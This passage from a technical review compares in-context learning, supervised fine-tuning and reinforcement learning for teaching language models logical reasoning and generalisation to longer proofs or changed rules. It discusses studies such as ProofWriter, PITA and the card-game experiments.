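This is good evidence that fine-tuning's in-distribution lead doesn't carry over to a changed grammar. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the examples don't show the new rules. A learner that had mastered the original grammar should treat "1 3 2" as a mistake in that position, so a low score on the altered language partly reflects good learning of the original one. The task also has no premises or conclusions, and tests whether a model can pick up a pattern from examples, which is only one part of learning to reason.

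### Why the results differ

The table compares the five studies. For Zhou and colleagues, it uses their models fine-tuned on English solutions.

| Study | Examples in the prompt and in fine-tuning | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | 5 and up to 6,400 | Real words, or extra premises | Fine-tuning far ahead |
| Zhou and colleagues | A few and 12,700 | Other logic datasets | Fine-tuning ahead in three of four comparisons |
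| Mosbach and colleagues | 16 and 16 | Misleading word overlap | Fine-tuning ahead in two middle sizes, otherwise about level |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Equal, up to 1,024 | Altered grammar rules | Level |
| Confavreux and colleagues | Equal, up to 400 | Only the individual points | Level |

Fine-tuning looks best in the two logic studies, which also have the largest gaps between the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of demonstrations. These gaps don't explain the whole difference in results, because five demonstrations of the same schema already showed the model the form of the answer it needed. Fine-tuning can also get more out of the same examples. In the formal language tasks, further passes over the examples improved fine-tuning results, but repeating examples in the prompt made results worse.

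The kind of change in the test seems to matter at least as much. When Bertolazzi and colleagues changed the words, the schemas used in training still led to the right answers, and fine-tuning kept its lead. That lead disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules.

This may also explain a result that Ghosh and colleagues regard as a contradiction. When they repeated their comparison on MNLI, training on sentence pairs from some genres and testing on others, fine-tuning beat in-context learning both within and across genres. They attribute this to natural-language datasets not clearly separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution examples, and suspect that some models saw MNLI in pretraining. But a change of genre doesn't alter what it means for one sentence to follow from another. If fine-tuning handles new content well and new rules poorly, it should do better than in-context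 learning on MNLI but lose that advantage on the altered grammars.

These results don't contradict the DeepMind study, which mainly compared how well models reason from supplied facts rather than how well they learn from solved examples.

Differences in scoring could explain part of the gap on syllogisms. Mosbach and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so a model couldn't lose points by writing something else. Bertolazzi and colleagues scored what the model wrote, and the base model hardly ever wrote "Nothing follows". They didn't report how much more probable that answer became when it was right, a measure that might have shown that the demonstrations taught the model something.

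The choice of model matters too, particularly for demonstrations. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2024) found that models differed widely in how well they generalised from demonstrations on tests of sentence structure. Pretraining data and later training explained more of the differences than size did, and models pretrained on code generalised better. Bertolazzi and colleagues' two models come from Llama-3 and Pythia, the two families with the lowest average scores for learning from the prompt in Ghosh and colleagues' main comparison. A Qwen or Mistral model might have made better use of the same five syllogisms.

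## Whether fine-tuned models can handle longer proofs than they were trained on

Longer proofs are a demanding test of whether a model has learned rules. The rules and vocabulary stay the same, so a model that has learned them should only need to apply the rules more times. Earlier results were mixed. Bertolazzi and colleagues' fine-tuned model lost 14 points when syllogisms grew from two premises to four, and Zhou and colleagues' models did much worse on the deepest FLD problems than on the rest.

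### How small errors add up

Some of the decline on longer proofs may come from errors accumulating over many steps, as with Stechly and colleagues' long arithmetic expressions. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets a whole proof of n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
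| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The same formula gives a rough yardstick for extrapolation. If a model gets a share a of proofs right at a familiar length m, slips alone predict this accuracy at length n:

$$a^{\,n/m}$$

We would expect a model that applies the rules equally well at any length to score near the prediction. A much lower score means that something else goes wrong. The comparison is rough, since some steps are harder than others and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake or reach the right answer through a bad proof.

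### Early results: RuleTaker and ProofWriter

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the RuleTaker problems that GLoRE later borrowed. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, and the model has to decide whether Bob is green. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to answer "true" or "false" without writing a proof, and varied the depth of the training questions.

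| Deepest training questions | Accuracy at depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fact is stated) | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

Training on just one more level of depth made a large difference. The scores near 11% are far below the chance level of 50% because a model trained only on stated facts learns to label everything else false, and most of the deep questions are about statements that can be proved true.

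The model trained to depth 3 clearly extrapolated to depth 5, but the skill was fragile. When Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers reword the facts and rules, the same model got only 21.7% right at depth 3 and 18.3% at depth 4. When they removed sentences that a proof depended on, the answer wrongly stayed "true" 19% of the time.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trained a larger model, T5-11B, to write proofs for nearly the same problems. One version wrote the whole proof at once. The other stated a single conclusion that followed from one rule. A program then added that conclusion to the facts and ran the model again, repeating this until nothing new followed. Both were trained on questions up to depth 3. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs and the percentage predicted from slips alone.

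| Depth | Whole proof at once | Predicted | One step at a time | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4 | | 90.4 | |
| 4 | 69.9 | 91 | 88.9 | 87 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 89 | 87.8 | 85 |

Accumulated slips can't explain the first version's collapse. The proofs weren't too hard for it either, because it got 89.3% at depth 5 when its training included that depth. The step-by-step version declined about as much as slips would predict. On a second variant of the data, where a statement could also be "unknown", it got 86.4% at depth 5, somewhat below the prediction of about 95%, while whole proofs fell to 35.1%.

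Depth 5 may not have been entirely new to the step-by-step version. It trained on every conclusion that followed from a set of facts and rules. In the depth-3 data, some of those conclusions were up to seven steps deep, although none of the questions were about them. The method is also wasteful because it proves everything it can before looking for the answer.

When writing whole proofs, the model got 72.9% of the depth-5 answers right but only 27.4% of the proofs. RoBERTa, which wrote no proofs, got 97.6% of the answers right after training to the same depth. The models and the exact data differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it raises the possibility that writing out a long proof can make the final answer less likely to be right.

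### PITA: training on proofs or on answers alone

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) directly tests whether fine-tuned models can handle longer proofs than they were trained on. Its dataset, PITA, has over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "if". The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A statement counts as true only if it holds whatever its variables stand for, so "if p, then p or q" is true and "if p, then q" is false.

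PITA has four splits, which differ in depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different states a proof passes through. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, where size is the number of variables and constants in the statement. Statements that differ only in their variable names count as the same.

| Split | Statements | Example | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.6 million | If p and q, then p or r | Broadest, shallow |
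| Imply ("if" only) | 11 million | If p, then if q, then p | Broad, shallow |
| Or | 8.7 million | If p, then q or r or p or s | Narrowest, deeper |
| Pigeonhole | 51,000 | If every pigeon is in one of its permitted holes, then two particular pigeons share a hole | Narrow, deepest |

The title compares the broad, shallow splits to a round loaf and the narrow, deep ones to a baguette. Pigeonhole statements need long proofs because each pigeon may have several permitted holes and the proof has to consider the combinations. Four pigeons with three permitted holes each have 81 combinations.

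A fixed search procedure generated the proofs. It tries the possible steps in a set order and backtracks when it reaches a dead end, and the training text includes the dead ends. For a false statement, the "proof" is the record of a search that failed to find one.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on statements with proofs up to the median length for the split, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Some models learned to write the proof and then the answer, and others to give only the answer. Both did well on new statements with proofs within the training length. The table gives average accuracy on statements with longer proofs for the largest Qwen models, which have 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole split and 32 billion for the others.

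| Split | Trained on answers only | Trained on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| Imply | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| Or | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 |

Training on proofs helped on the two broad splits and hurt on the two deep ones. The average difference on the pigeonhole split was 47 points, and the researchers report that the answer-only models led by up to 50. The other two model families showed the same pattern. However, individual runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for the proof-trained models on pigeonhole and 25 on Imply.

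### When the share of true statements changes

These accuracies are hard to interpret because the length cutoff also changed the proportion of true statements. In the Imply split, 99.0% of the training statements were true, but only 14.3% of the test statements were. This is probably because the search stops as soon as it finds a proof but has to try every option before it fails. Short proofs therefore tend to belong to true statements, so a model trained on them can lower its loss by usually answering "true".

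In this test, always answering "false" would score 85.7% on Imply and 86.8% on the pigeonhole split, higher than any of the four averages in the table for those splits. The paper's chance level instead assumes a guesser who answers "true" as often as "true" was the correct answer in training. That guesser would score only about 15% on Imply.

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones, is a better measure here because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% whatever the mix of the two. The proof-trained models have a range of possible scores because Tong and colleagues didn't record whether the outputs that never reached an answer were for true or false statements.

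| Split | True in training | True in test | Balanced accuracy, answers only | Balanced accuracy, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 35.6 | 33.6 | 79.7 | 87.9 to 88.9 |
| Imply | 99.0 | 14.3 | 59.1 | 66.6 to 69.6 |
| Or | 64.6 | 38.7 | 100.0 | 96.2 to 97.1 |
| Pigeonhole | 39.6 | 13.2 | 90.5 | 33.8 to 59.4 |

The reversal remains, but the advantage of proofs on Imply shrinks from 42 points to between 7 and 11. Most of the original gap arose because the answer-only models answered "true" for nearly three-quarters of the false statements. Full is better evidence that proofs help, because its share of true statements hardly changed. On the pigeonhole split, the answer-only models were right about every true statement and 80.9% of the false ones, so they weren't just repeating one answer.

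### Proofs that never end and proofs that don't hold

On the pigeonhole split, 49.4% of the proof-trained models' outputs hit the limit of 32,000 tokens before reaching an answer, and Tong and colleagues counted them as wrong. In one case, the model copied the correct search exactly for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. It never recovered from this one error, as the compounding calculation would suggest, even though the correct proof would have fitted easily within the limit.

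Unfinished proofs don't explain the whole gap. About two-thirds of the outputs that reached an answer were correct, still well below the answer-only score of 83.4%.

The researchers also ran generated proofs through Lean, using one 7-billion-weight model and 100 of the longer problems per split.

| Split | Correct answers | Correct answers with a sound record of the search | Valid proofs among answers of "true" |
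|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 72 | 19 of 29 |
| Imply | 59 | 23 | 1 of 37 |
| Or | 95 | 86 | 32 of 32 |
| Pigeonhole | 48 | 30 | 0 of 15 |

Many of the model's "true" answers on Imply must have been wrong, since only about 14% of the test statements are true, and a false statement has no valid proof. But the third column shows that even correct answers often followed a faulty search. On average, the model completed 82% of a pigeonhole search and 74% of an Imply search before its first invalid step. It had evidently learned a good deal about individual steps, but answer accuracy alone would greatly overstate how often it could prove a statement.

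### How a model can answer without a proof

The answer-only models may have succeeded without carrying out the long proofs internally. The Or split only requires checking whether the first variable appears again in a list. The written search works through the list bracket by bracket, but a model that can compare all the words in its input may find the match directly. Depth in PITA measures the length of one particular search, and there may be a much shorter way to the answer.

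A more serious weakness of the pigeonhole split is that its 51,000 statements come from only 36 sets of conditions, bracketed in every possible way. Moving brackets within a chain of "and"s or "or"s changes the search but never the answer. If the same conditions appeared on both sides of the length cutoff, which seems likely, an answer-only model could have recognised them from training. A test on new sets of conditions would show how much of the 83.4% depends on this.

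Tong and colleagues tested whether the difference came from seeing proofs in training or from writing them in the test. They took models already trained on proofs and trained them further on either answers only or more proofs, keeping the amount of target text about equal. The median scores for answers only and for more proofs were 69% and 82% on Full, 30% and 57% on Imply, 100% and 96.5% on Or, and 48% and 2% on the pigeonhole split, where they used a much smaller model. Each figure comes from only four or five runs, but the pattern suggests that writing proofs in the test, rather than seeing them in training, helps on broad problems and hurts on deep ones.

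### A simpler task with a scaling argument

To test whether the reversal was peculiar to PITA, the researchers built a smaller task from transitive inference, the step from "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to "X implies Z". The task has B separate chains (the breadth) of D symbols each (the depth). The model is given two symbols and must predict whether the first leads to the second. It trains on pairs that are close together in a chain and is tested on pairs farther apart. In the main experiments, whenever the first symbol did not lead to the second, the two came from different chains, so the model only had to detect whether they shared a chain.

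When a one-layer network answered immediately, its accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly as 1/B² as the number of chains, B, grew. Another network first listed every symbol in the chain containing the pair's second symbol, and its accuracy stayed high. The list contains the same symbols whether the pair is close or distant, and the network had no information about their order, so a distant pair looked like a close one. The network generalised much less well when the list stopped as soon as it reached the pair's first symbol.

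Depth had the opposite effect, favoring the network that answered immediately. The maximum chain length that this network could handle accurately in training grew in proportion to its width H, the number of values it uses to represent a symbol. For the network that wrote the list, this length grew only with √H, so chains twice as long needed a network four times as wide.

The reason is that a long list drowns out the one symbol that matters. The network gives all L symbols in its input equal weight and so works with their average. If each symbol is a list of H random values with variance 1, and all the symbols are different, each value in the average has variance 1/L. If the first symbol appears again in the list, it counts twice, and the variance is

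$$\frac{(L-2)\cdot 1 + 2^2}{L^2} = \frac{1}{L}\left(1 + \frac{2}{L}\right)$$

For an input of L symbols, the network has to detect an excess of 2/L in the variance of H noisy values. It can estimate that variance to within a fraction of about √(2/H), which is 5% when H = 800. The excess is 20% for an input of 10 symbols, which is easy to detect, but only 2% for an input of 100. The limit on L is therefore around √(2H).

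The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, gives this dilution as the reason long proofs hurt performance. Dilution may contribute to the failures in PITA, but the argument assumes the model has already written a complete and correct list, whereas the most visible failure in PITA was that the models couldn't finish. The paper itself treats the small task only as an analogy.

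Tong and colleagues also limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning on fixed, formal proofs. They don't claim that the reversal holds for natural-language chains of thought or for chains of thought that models learn through reinforcement learning. For problems that are both broad and deep, they think improving long reasoning may be more feasible than relying on direct answers.

### Keeping each step short

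ProofWriter's step-by-step version did well on longer proofs because the model never had to write a long proof. Yang, Li and colleagues returned to this idea in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). They trained small models from scratch to evaluate nested expressions such as "add 1 to the square of double 2", keeping only the last digit of each result. Two models learned from the same solutions, but one saw the whole solution so far at every step, while the other saw only the current subproblem and passed its answer back.

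| Length, relative to the training limit | Whole solution visible | Only the subproblem visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| More than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The first model's performance again falls much too steeply for accumulated errors to explain. Yang and colleagues argue that a model that has the whole solution in its context can learn a shortcut that relies on text outside the current subproblem, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the answer in training. Hiding that text removes the shortcut. The second model's performance declined only when some subproblems became longer than any in training.

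This is arithmetic, but a related experiment is closer to deduction. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model to break up satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. They report better accuracy on long problems, while the model needed only a small amount of text in its context at a time.

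In larger systems, a program called a harness can divide the problem. It controls what text the model sees in each call and lets the model write code or pass pieces of the problem to fresh copies of itself. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights inside such a harness on short tasks, and it improved on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The same model trained without a harness generally improved less on the long versions, even where it did better on the short ones.

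These experiments are only indirect evidence about proofs. The tasks mostly involve finding, counting or sorting information in long texts. The task closest to logic is following links through a graph, which resembles chaining implications, but the model could write a short program for it that works on a graph of any size. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning for these tests, so the gains don't show how well supervised fine-tuning would have generalized to the longer tasks.

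## Whether weak transfer is inherent in fine-tuning or depends on how it is done

Several of the better results so far, including the gains on longer tasks inside a harness, came from reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. One explanation is that imitating given solutions makes a model memorise them, however good they are. Another is that many fine-tuning experiments used a single fixed prompt, answers without reasoning, short training or poor solutions, and that fine-tuning would transfer well without these faults. Researchers can test the second explanation by correcting the faults while keeping the fine-tuning loss.

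### Given solutions and a model's own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning copies given solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own. For the latter, most of the studies below use a method called GRPO or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the better ones more probable by giving attempt i the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

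where r holds the rewards of all the attempts at that problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

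Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds already. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics problems with pictures, using training data from the same source. Their weakest model rose from an average of 30.3% to 33.0% with fine-tuning and 31.4% with GRPO. Their strongest rose from 48.9% to 53.6% with fine-tuning and 54.2% with GRPO. The differences between the methods are small, but fine-tuning helped the weakest model more and GRPO helped the strongest more, as one would expect.

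The solutions used for fine-tuning can contain steps that a model would hardly ever find by itself, but training on them can also override habits that were serving it well. *What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between covering new behaviour and staying compatible with what the model already does. The fine-tuning loss pushes up the score of a target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds least likely. This is useful when the unlikely token is the key step of a proof, but it changes the model needlessly when the token is just part of an unfamiliar phrase.

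### A card game with a changed rule

The best-known evidence against fine-tuning comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In their card game, the model got four playing cards and had to combine their values into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

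The researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B so that it gave answers in the right format, then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. Under the new rule, the starting model solved 11.5% of the problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, and further fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions ("turn north") but had to use relative ones ("turn left") in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct moves from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Guessing among the six permitted moves would get about 17%, so the fine-tuned model must have been making a systematic mistake, such as still naming compass points.

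The damage from fine-tuning is clear in both tasks. The benefit of reinforcement learning in the card game was only 3.5 points, and it depended on letting the model try again after a program marked its answer wrong. In a separate experiment with one attempt per problem, the gain under the new rule was 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts.

The fine-tuning targets also listed only the cards, their values and a correct formula, with none of the trial and error that finding the formula takes. Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned on prompts that contained failed attempts and the program's comments, and performance under the new rule still declined. They concluded that memorisation comes from fine-tuning itself and not from the data. But this experiment varied the attempts and kept the rule the same, so the model could still fit the training data without using the sentence about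 face cards.

The test may also be flawed. The paper's example prompt for the new rule gives the values as 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but as 10 in the answer template. If the real prompts had the same inconsistency, some of the failures under the new rule were reasonable. That wouldn't explain why fine-tuning did so much worse than reinforcement learning, since both models received the same prompts.

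### Varied prompts and worked steps

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and examined the fine-tuned models' errors. After fine-tuning on answers alone, Llama solved 71% of problems under the training rule and none when the face cards counted as 5. When the researchers stated a new rule in the prompt but graded the answers by the old one, Llama scored 68%. It had evidently kept its skill at the game, but its answers no longer depended on the rule in the prompt.

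The models usually followed the new instructions early in training but lost this ability as training went on. The sentence about face cards was the same in every training prompt, so they could ignore it without doing worse in training. Qwen is a partial exception, because in the card game it scored 23% with face cards worth 5 and only 1% when graded by the old rule, so something other than following the old rule was limiting it.

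Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the data while keeping the ordinary loss. They varied the values of the face cards from one training example to the next, and they added worked steps to the answers. The table gives Llama's success rates in percent.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
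| Answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Worked steps | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Worked steps, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varying the rules in training was enough when the new values were small, but it barely helped on the test Chu and colleagues used, where the values go up to 13. No training problem contained a number above 10, so that test changes the arithmetic as well as the rule, and the model needed worked steps to do well on it. In this game, worked steps alone restored nearly all of the transfer.

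In a second task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, varied prompts mattered more. When the researchers renamed the four moves "1" to "4", Qwen solved no puzzles after training on answers, 80% after training on worked steps, and 98% after training on worked steps with varied names. On a larger grid with two boxes instead of one, the same three versions of Qwen solved 19%, 28% and 40%.

These results refute the claim that the fine-tuning loss itself prevents transfer to a new rule. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, because the worked steps came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models copied that model's correct solutions and did not have to discover how to solve the problems themselves. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also sometimes poor. Llama solved only 43%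 of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after fine-tuning on worked steps, so the baseline's low scores on the harder puzzles are weak evidence of poor transfer.

Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to its original weights, as Morishita and colleagues had done with their logic corpus. A strong penalty on changes to the weights kept the model following instructions, but it learned the task less well. After training on answers alone, Llama solved 62% of Sokoban puzzles with numbered moves, up from none, while its score on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%.

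### The same comparison on logic problems

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* compares the two methods on deductive logic instead of games, using generated proofs, and then tests the models on logic puzzles from other sources. Each training problem lists facts and rules about people with invented attributes, followed by four statements, of which exactly one can be proved. The generating program builds a proof for every statement and then breaks three of the proofs by removing or reversing a premise, so the wrong options look much like the right one.

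The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on problems with proof depths of 1 to 8. They trained one copy on 100,000 given proofs, with two passes through the set. They trained another by reinforcement learning on about the same number of its own attempts, rewarding correct final answers. They rewarded two more copies regardless of correctness, one for using the right answer format and the other at random.

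| Qwen3-4B | New problems of the training kind | BBH logical deduction | ZebraLogic | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.35 | 84.55 | 64.70 | 42.55 | 83.93 |
| Fine-tuned on proofs | 97.30 | 35.85 | 4.12 | 9.22 | 57.65 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 90.30 | 93.35 | 75.10 | 46.34 | 88.15 |
| Rewarded for format | 37.43 | 85.15 | 62.48 | 44.07 | 83.70 |
| Rewarded at random | 32.17 | 84.02 | 61.52 | 43.62 | 83.45 |

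The BBH problems involve finding the order of five or seven objects, and ZebraLogic has puzzles about who lives in which house. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MATH-500 has competition math problems.

Fine-tuning gave the best score on the training task but sharply lowered scores on all the other tests. Reinforcement learning improved scores on every test, including the two on logic. The format reward left the other scores almost unchanged, so a tidier answer format can't account for those improvements. This matters because Lyu had found that tidier formatting accounted for much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in another set of models.

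### Did fine-tuning destroy the reasoning or the answer format?

The fine-tuned model's scores are too low to be explained by poor reasoning alone. Random guessing would get 25% on GPQA-Diamond, but the model got 9.22%. If its readable answers were right at least a quarter of the time, at most 37% of its outputs contained a readable answer. Its 4.12% on ZebraLogic is also below chance unless each question had more than 24 options.

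The training targets ended with the answer inside special tags, while the prompts for GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests asked for the answer in a box. A model that kept using the tags would have lost marks for correct answers. But the reinforcement-learning model trained with the same tags and still did well, so training with the tags doesn't by itself lower scores.

The mathematics scores show that format can't be the whole explanation. All the tests used the same prompt, so if the model had only left out the box on a fixed share of problems, each score should have fallen by the same proportion. Instead, the model kept 69% of its original score on MATH-500, 44% on the harder AMC problems and 12% on the still harder AIME 2024. The losses grew with difficulty, as one would expect if the model no longer reasoned at length.

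The 100,000 training proofs would teach the model to write solutions without trial and error, which a puzzle about houses usually requires. A program found each proof by searching through the possible inferences, but the training target showed only the finished derivation. In correct answers to new problems of the training kind, the fine-tuned model stated an average of 6.6 conclusions on the way to its answer, compared with 50.5 for the reinforcement-learning model. Of the fine-tuned model's statements, 98.2% followed from the facts, slightly more than the other model's 94.6%.

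The study therefore compares two kinds of solution as well as two kinds of training. A more informative test would fine-tune another copy of Qwen3-4B on the long, correct solutions that the reinforcement-learning model wrote, as Lin and colleagues did with their games. If that copy also collapsed on ZebraLogic, the fine-tuning loss would be a much more likely cause.

Morishita and colleagues' models, by contrast, improved on other logic tests after fine-tuning on the same number of generated problems. Much of the difference could come from their gentler optimiser, or from the demonstrations in most of their test prompts, which would have shown the models how to answer. It is therefore hard to treat the fall to 4.12% as the normal result of fine-tuning on logic.

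The content of the problems mattered for reinforcement learning too. Training on problems that used only "if … then" rules raised the average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 0.49 points. Training on problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all" raised it by 8.10 points, even though the proofs were somewhat shorter. Reinforcement learning did not remove the limit on length either. The models trained on the deepest proofs, up to depth 12 or 14, fell to about chance on proofs three times as deep.

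### Mathematics training and scores in other fields

Huan and colleagues made a similar comparison using models trained on mathematics. They surveyed more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while fine-tuned ones often lost some. Because those models also differ in many other ways, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method. They fine-tuned it on long solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer, and separately used reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding correct answers.

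| Test | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

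On science and planning, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning, so it clearly transferred to some subjects. The gap is in coding and in tasks that need little reasoning. (The paper's average for reinforcement learning on the science, planning, coding and medical tests, 60.0, looks like a misprint, because the four scores average 51.0.)

Some of the losses again seem to come from the form of the answer. HaluEval questions take a "yes" or "no" answer, so a score of 2.3% is too low to come from guessing. A model that has learned to write pages of mathematical reasoning may fail to give a one-word verdict in the form needed for scoring. That would still be a serious fault for users, but it wouldn't be a loss of reasoning.

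Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves a model further from its original state. The fine-tuned model's word probabilities did change more, but the average shift in internal states, which they also measured, fits this explanation poorly. On tests that need little reasoning, that shift was nearly the same for the fine-tuned model (38.2) and the other model (36.9), although their average scores were 21.1 and 53.2.

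### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, again keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, as in earlier experiments, the model had improved a great deal at mathematics but only a little at other reasoning, and it followed instructions less well.

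They then continued training to eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell early in training, then recovered and ended higher than they had started. The model's answers became much longer as scores fell and shorter again as they recovered. At first the model seems to have copied the length of the solutions while trying unproductive approaches, and only later learned to check its work and finish. Some of the drop may also come from answers cut off at the length limit, which count as wrong.

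Several tests showed the same dip and recovery when the researchers kept the learning rate constant, so the recovery did not require a lower rate late in training. Under the most aggressive schedule, with 16 passes and a high constant rate, scores later fell again, even in mathematics. Too much training can therefore lower scores, but this happened much later than the earlier studies might suggest.

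Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps and examples per step, eight passes through 2,560 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. If fine-tuning only made the model memorise solutions, one would expect repetition to give the lower score, because it encourages memorisation.

The quality and form of the solutions mattered at least as much as the length of training. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base before training and after eight passes through different sets of about 20,000 examples.

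| Training solutions | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long, with correct answers | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the exploratory part | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath's, for the same problems | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Long, for a toy arithmetic game | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training on the long solutions raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 19.2 points. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, the result doubled from 0.25 to 0.51. The test has only 198 questions, but this gain is far larger than sampling error would explain. The fall to 38.4% with the NuminaMath solutions might be partly chance, though coding fell by 17 points on a larger test.

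People wrote NuminaMath's solutions, which are often short and skip steps. Earlier studies of fine-tuning commonly used them, so some reports of weak transfer may reflect these solutions rather than fine-tuning itself. But the better solutions also came from a model in the same family as Qwen3-14B, the model being trained, so their style was probably closer to what it would have written anyway. By Gu and colleagues' reasoning, that similarity alone should make fine-tuning less disruptive. Ren and colleagues got similar results with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which is evidence against the shared model family being the main cause, but those solutions were also long and machine-written.

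The toy game is Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Its solutions contain a lot of trying, checking and backtracking, but no science or programming. Training on them still raised scores by 8.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and 6.3 points on coding, probably because the model learned to try, check and backtrack on other problems too.

Weaker models benefited much less. Training on the long mathematics solutions raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and only 1.9 on coding. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, hardly improved on anything and kept writing very long answers. Size was not the only factor. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker than Qwen3-14B, rose from 20.9% on GPQA-Diamond, which is below chance, to 41.4%. After training on the toy game, it scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing.

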